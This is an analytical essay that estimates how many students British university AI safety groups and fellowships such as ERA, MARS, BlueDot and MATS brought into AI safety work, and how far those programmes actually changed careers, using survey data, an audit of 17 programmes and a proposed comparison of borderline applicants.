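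The real overlap must be greater, because Clay relied on LinkedIn, where people are less likely to mention junior programmes than prestigious ones. A student's first reading group is the step most likely to be left out. Organisations that give advice add to the overlap. 80,000 Hours tells Nanda's story as an example of what its advisers can do, while Bergal uses it to support university groups and other programmes that her team funds. Both uses are fair, but a count of entrants should include him only once. Brewer could appear on the lists of EA Oxford, ERA, the Centre for the Governance of AI and 80,000 Hours.

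Around 80% of the people in the dataset were working in AI safety. Clay calls this figure directional because it came from a quick analysis with AI tools and subjective judgements about which jobs qualified. The dataset covers only a third to a half of all alumni. One reader pointed out that MATS had 446 alumni, about twice as many as Clay found, and suspected that those who had left the field were less likely to mention the programme. If everyone missing from the dataset had left the field, the true figure would be 27% to 40%. That is surely too low, because some people keep no public profile and others hold jobs senior enough that they no longer list a fellowship.

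For ERA, the dataset allows a rough estimate of British students. If 80% of its 84 alumni were in safety work, that is about 67 people. ERA's list of 28 fellows, evidently from 2024, includes four who were clearly students at British universities at the time and another six who had studied at one. Applying those proportions to the 67 gives about 10 who were students at the time, or 24 including former students. Some of them will have been doing safety work before ERA.

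A count of British students also leaves out much of what the Cambridge course achieved. Ryan Kidd took the first AGI Safety Fundamentals course while doing a physics PhD at the University of Queensland, and has helped lead MATS since late 2022. The count would exclude him, but students from Britain have since gone through MATS.

### Jobs at AI companies

Job titles at AI companies do not always show whether someone is doing safety work. For example, training a model to follow instructions may make it safer, easier to sell, or both.

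Few fellows seem to have gone into capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone from MATS said that eight of its alumni worked in safety for every one in capabilities. Another reader, citing an analysis of MATS alumni, put the figure at about three in capabilities for every 100 in safety. These figures probably differ because they use different samples and definitions.

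People disagree more about whether a few people in capabilities jobs cancel out the good done by the rest. One commenter imagined a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, so safety gains even though half the graduates went into capabilities. The argument assumes that the ratio is what matters. If the 500 new capabilities researchers bring dangerous systems a year closer, and the new safety researchers cannot make up for the lost time, the world may be worse off.

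A broader objection is that people worried about AI helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so recruiting more such people could backfire again. Bergal replied that anyone who blames the movement for these companies should also credit it with the early work on catastrophic risks, and that without it the world would face those risks with less understanding. She also thinks new recruits can do little to speed up AI now that so many other people and so much money are involved. That is persuasive for an ordinary graduate, but less so for an exceptional one who starts a company.

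The issue makes little difference to a simple count. Removing a tenth of the entrants would reduce a count of 100 to 90, and the other uncertainties are much larger.

### A range for the total

Each estimate so far covers one course, one fellowship or one sample. They cannot be added up, because the same person may have taken the 2022 course, attended ERA and answered the 2023 survey. A better approach is to start with the whole field.

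BlueDot estimated in late 2025 that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety. If 16% of them had been undergraduates at Oxford or Cambridge, as in the 2020 survey, that would be 320 people. In the same survey, 155 of the 217 respondents (71%) had had some contact with a local group. The same share of the 320 would be about 230 people. In 2023, 25% named a university group among their main influences, which would reduce the figure to 80.

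Open Philanthropy chose its respondents from its own network, in which Oxford and Cambridge were probably overrepresented, and the field has since recruited from many more places. Halving the universities' share to 8% would reduce the estimates to about 115 and 40.

| Basis | Who it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Public biographies | People named in connection with an Oxford or Cambridge group | 5 |
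| 2022 alignment course | Oxford and Cambridge students, one round only | 5–21 |
| ERA profiles | Current and former students of British universities | 10–24 |
| 2023 survey | Respondents influenced by an Oxford or Cambridge group | 14–43 |
| Size of the field | Oxford and Cambridge undergraduates with some link to a group | 40–230 |

The last row gives the closest answer for Oxford and Cambridge, but it leaves out people who entered the field and later left, and those who came to either university only as graduate students. Students elsewhere in Britain who came through BlueDot, ERA or MARS would add to the total. Two of the four current British students in ERA's 2024 group were at University College London and Warwick. A reasonable range for all British universities is therefore about 50 to 300 entrants, with a best guess of 100 to 150.

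Spread over the years since 2015, about when the average respondent to the 2020 survey first heard of effective altruism, that guess is roughly 9 to 14 people a year. Georgia Tech's group placed at least 15 in its best year. Oxford and Cambridge have older groups, paid organisers and a summer fellowship nearby, so together they could plausibly have matched that in an ordinary year, especially once ChatGPT had made the subject familiar and the field had more jobs.

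## Whether the groups changed those careers

The best guess of 100 to 150 entrants includes people who would have gone into AI safety without any student group. A group can still help these people enter sooner or better prepared. Even a group that completely changes a student's career may add little to the field if the student takes a job that someone equally good would otherwise have had.

Even if the groups greatly changed the career of Anna, the invented mathematician who ended up at the UK AI Security Institute, the institute may have turned down a runner-up who was nearly as good. In that case, it gained only the difference between the two, and the gain to the wider field depends on whether the runner-up found another safety job or went to work outside the field, such as at a bank.

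Each of these claims needs different evidence. Testing whether Anna would have entered the field anyway requires comparing her with similar students who had no such help. Testing whether the help affected how quickly she entered requires recording when she and those students started work. Only the employer knows who else it considered for her job.

### Why a high placement rate can mislead

Students who already care about AI safety are the most likely to apply to a programme about it, and the organisers then choose the most promising applicants. Suppose 100 students apply for 20 places. Twenty of them are so determined that 60% will enter the field with or without the programme, compared with 5% of the other 80. If the organisers pick the determined 20, they can report that 12 of their 20 participants went into AI safety, against four of the 80 they rejected, even if the programme had no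 effect on anyone's career.

The Cambridge programmes are highly selective. ERA accepted well under a tenth of its applicants in 2023, and many of its 2026 fellows already had experience in the field.

In a 2024 MATS survey of its alumni, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, thinks this may be the most significant finding in the MATS report, because people willing to do research unpaid are the most likely to have got into the field anyway. But someone might also work unpaid because they saw no other way in. MARS doesn't pay any of its participants, and some of them may still have needed the programme to enter the field.

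The most careful attempt to allow for selection concerns AI Safety Camp, which puts people interested in the field into project teams with a research mentor. The organisers commissioned Holton and Yagudin, who looked up 101 participants from three online camps. Of these, 21 had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Eight of the 21 had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field. Holton and Yagudin estimated that 5–10% of participants became safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

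This is an informed judgement and could be wrong in either direction: the eight might have started publishing without the camp, and some of the 13 experienced researchers might never have turned to safety without it. Yagudin had attended the camp, though Holton investigated independently. Holton had expected nearly everyone to be heading into AI safety already, and was surprised by how many researchers owed their position to the camp. A headline figure can therefore be largely, but not entirely, due to selection.

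### What 17 programmes publish

In 2026 Thomas-Walters audited the published results of 17 talent programmes, including BlueDot Impact, MARS and ERA. She was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes. She used AI tools to find and extract their claims, then checked every figure against the live page.

| Published evidence | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
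| Outcome measures chosen before the participants started | 0 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate for the survey behind the claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside the headline figure | 2 |

Response rates matter because people with good news may be more likely to reply. MATS reported that 72 alumni, 46% of those eligible, answered its survey, and that 78% of respondents were working on alignment or a closely related subject. The figure for all eligible alumni would be about 36% if none of the people who didn't reply were doing such work, and about 90% if all of them were.

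The Cambridge programmes' own pages support the audit's findings. BlueDot Impact has published no method for its claim that 25% of graduates find impactful roles within six months. It did publish a method for its older estimate that 20 people entered the field who would not otherwise have done so, but that method had no comparison group.

In a hiring document for 2026, ERA claims "high counterfactual impact" on the careers of more than 120 researchers, but its outcomes page contains only testimonials and examples. CAISH advertised the third round of MARS by naming conferences where earlier participants had published. A conference paper is good evidence that a student did some research, but the student may since have left the field, or might have written a similar paper with a university supervisor instead.

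The audit covers only public evidence. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without releasing the results, and that he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. Funders may therefore know more than everyone else, but outsiders, including students deciding how to spend the summer, cannot check how those investigations dealt with selection.

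Publishing more doesn't have to take long. The audit prompted ML4Good, which runs training camps in AI safety, to release an assessment it had used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate and a full cost per outcome but no comparison group, which ML4Good said it aimed to have for its next cohort.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got into a programme with those who narrowly missed out. Suppose a programme scores its applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. Someone who scored 71 is probably much like someone who scored 69, so if people just above the cut-off enter AI safety far more often than those just below it, the programme is probably the reason. This is a regression discontinuity design, in which researchers plot outcomes against scores and look for a jump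 at the cut-off. Others have used it to study research grants and start-up accelerators.

Her main measure of success would be whether someone was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. Researchers could usually check this on LinkedIn instead of running a survey. They should look up both groups in the same way, ideally without knowing who had been admitted, and publish their definitions beforehand so that nobody can change them to get a better result. Programmes would also need the applicants' consent, or a documented legal justification, to use the scores for this purpose. For students, 18 months is often too short, because a first-year who took part in MARS would still be at university.

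The method depends on luck playing a large part in who falls just above or just below the cut-off. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* gives reasons to think it does. Reviewers often have little time for each application, and qualities such as motivation and good judgement about research hardly show up in a CV. In an unsigned analysis of admissions data from MATS (2026), information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three successive rounds. A coding test helped predict who got in, but not how highly their mentors rated them afterwards. Mentors rated only the people who got in, so these figures probably understate how well applications separate strong candidates from weak ones, but candidates near the cut-off are more alike and therefore harder to tell apart.

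The main practical difficulty is the number of people needed. Suppose 15 of the 30 people just above the line enter the field, compared with nine of the 30 just below it. The rates are 50% and 30%, a gap of 20 percentage points. To see whether chance could easily explain the gap, divide it by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would typically vary by luck from one such study to the next:

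Gap in standard errors = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each group who enter (0.5 and 0.3), and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in each group. With 30 people in each group, the standard error is about 0.124, so the gap of 0.2 is about 1.6 standard errors. Researchers conventionally want about two standard errors before they treat a result as more than chance. With 150 people in each group and the same entry rates, the gap is about 3.6 standard errors.

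| People on each side | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Plausible range for the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.4 points | 1.6 | −4 to 44 points |
| 90 | 7.1 points | 2.8 | 6 to 34 points |
| 150 | 5.5 points | 3.6 | 9 to 31 points |

The smallest study was too small to tell whether the programme worked, so its result alone does not show that the programme failed. Researchers need far more people to detect smaller effects. If the true rates were 50% and 40%, they would need about 380 people on each side of the comparison for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

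BlueDot trained 3,500 people in 2024 and could probably find enough borderline applicants by itself, but ERA could not. If half of each group of 24 fellows had been close to the cut-off and ERA ran two rounds a year, it would need more than six years to reach 150 fellows just above the cut-off, and the fellowship would have changed a good deal by then. ERA, LASR Labs and similar programmes would therefore have to pool their data, measuring how far each applicant was from the cut-off for their programme. This would estimate the average effect of such fellowships but would be much less informative about any one of them.

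MARS is harder to include because its mentors choose their own participants, so an applicant may narrowly miss a place on one project and fall far short on another. The method is even less useful for talks, socials and one-to-ones, which have no cut-off. These activities are the most likely to reach a student who has never heard of AI safety.

The results would also need careful interpretation, because some rejected applicants get into another programme. Many ERA alumni have done a second fellowship, and people who just miss a place at ERA presumably apply elsewhere too. If LASR Labs takes them, the comparison may show that ERA made little difference, even though they needed one programme or the other.

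Rejection can also put people off. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* mentions a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or a Redwood Research programme turned them down. If that is common, rejection itself causes some of the gap between accepted and rejected applicants, and the gap overstates how much the programme helps.

Even so, this comparison would be much better than asking successful alumni whether a programme helped. A lottery among borderline applicants would be better still, because chance alone would decide who got in. One critic in the discussion of the audit suggested that MATS randomise admission for a single round. Kidd objected that MATS mentors are volunteers who choose whom they work with, and that a slightly worse group could waste their time. Thomas-Walters pointed out that her proposal avoids this problem because it uses past admissions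 decisions.

### Speed, screening and exceptional people

Kidd also said that MATS mainly aimed to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, so it would be a mistake to judge it only by whether they would have got there eventually. This is a fair point, and researchers can test whether MATS sped up entry by following admitted and rejected applicants for longer. If 50% of those admitted and 30% of those rejected are in the field after 18 months, but 55% and 53% are after four years, the programme mainly brought people in sooner. If the 20-point gap remains, it probably changed who entered.

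The existing evidence on speed is modest. In the 2024 survey, 10% of MATS alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Together that is only about a quarter of respondents, for a programme that mainly aims to speed people up, though the survey did not ask the same question about jobs. A head start is worth more if dangerous systems arrive soon. Kidd expects AGI within a few years, in which case a student who starts a year earlier might do twice as much useful work before it arrives. The same head start would matter far less over a forty-year career.

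Another reply was that programmes help employers even if they bring no one new into the field, because a place on a selective fellowship is a sign that a candidate is good. Employers do seem to value this. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations relied above all on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague, both of which a fellowship provides. In a separate 2025 survey, when alumni said how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

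The saving to employers is real, but it makes the comparison of borderline applicants harder to interpret. Suppose two equally good people want the same job, and ERA admits one of them. That person gets a reference from their mentor and then the job, while the other takes a job in another field. The comparison counts this as a success for ERA, but the field would have gained one researcher either way. Thomas-Walters suggests asking employers, when they hire, who else was on the shortlist and what they would have done without the successful candidate. Managers may be inclined to praise the person they have just chosen, but they can answer these questions better than anyone else. None of the 17 programmes had published evidence on what employers would have done.

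The most serious objection to her method is that a study of people near the cut-off would leave out exceptional participants. Someone who has worked with ML4Good said that it ran its camps mostly for the best three of about 15 participants, who often had more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied to a similar objection that the most impressive applicants were also the most likely to have found a safety job on their own, so a programme might make the most difference to people near the cut-off.

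Her answer works for exceptional people who have already decided to work on AI safety, but talented students also get the best offers from other industries. Neel Nanda would almost certainly have had a successful career without help from the movement, and he nearly started it at Jane Street. For someone like him, the important question is why he chose AI safety, and ability alone doesn't explain that.

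One such person can also create jobs for others. A respondent to the 2024 MATS survey said that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme. If so, Apollo's founding matters more than many ordinary placements, but a placement rate would count its founder as one success. Alejandro Ortega, who once led EA Oxford, now works at Apollo.

It is also unclear whether organisers can recognise exceptional people in advance. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers, in which the two who eventually did best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The person from ML4Good, by contrast, could not remember anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted finishing in the top tenth. But in a camp of 15, the bottom tenth is only one or two people, so such surprises would be rare even if the ratings were poor. Some exceptional researchers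 may therefore be close to the cut-off, but a study of a few hundred people would include too few of them to measure their effect. It makes sense to use the comparison for typical participants and investigate the outstanding ones case by case, asking what other offers they had and what their former employers and supervisors expected them to do.

### Whether the field still lacks junior researchers

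How much the groups add also depends on whether employers struggle to find the kind of people the groups train. In the MATS interviews of late 2025, technical organisations were mainly short of senior people who could supervise others. Many talented juniors wanted to enter the field, but a senior researcher can supervise only a few of them properly, so organisations mostly hired people who could work with little help. This finding is more believable because MATS trains early-career researchers and has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many there are. But there were few interviews, and MATS presented the results as impressions.

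The number of people finishing fellowships supports the same conclusion. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. That is at least as many people as BlueDot thought were working full-time in the whole field in late 2025. Some people do more than one fellowship and others already have safety jobs, but the field would still have to grow very quickly to employ most of the rest.

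AI is likely to make the competition harder. Organisations in the MATS interviews expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, as AI systems took over more routine experiments and programming. Senior engineers also got more out of these systems, because they could tell when AI-written code was badly designed, whereas juniors often accepted it. A student who learns to program at ARBOx now therefore faces a tougher market than one who did so in 2023, though the training may still help them judge AI output.

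80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* argues that the field still needs more good people. Some jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but usually only a few are suitable, and those few tend to get several offers. The best candidate is often much better than the next best, and organisations may fail to fill a post, especially a senior one. 80,000 Hours exists partly to steer people toward such careers, so it has more reason than MATS to emphasise the shortage.

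The two accounts are compatible, because an employer can have hundreds of applications and still struggle to find someone who can work without close supervision. A typical junior researcher hired in 2026 probably beat a runner-up who would have done nearly as well. A student who can already choose good research questions is much harder to replace. Good recruits were probably also harder to replace in 2020, when Nanda graduated, than they are now, because the field was far smaller and had few training programmes.

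The groups' most useful recruits may also be people who don't go into research. According to a review that Thomas-Walters cites, the field is short of senior mentors, grantmakers, experienced operations staff, and people who can build and run programmes. Organisations in the MATS interviews also wanted more people who could manage projects and support researchers, particularly in governance. Student groups give people early practice at this work, although many of their technical members would rather do research. Someone who has run CAISH for two years may be closer to filling one of these gaps than a graduate with a workshop paper, though they are not yet an experienced head of operations.
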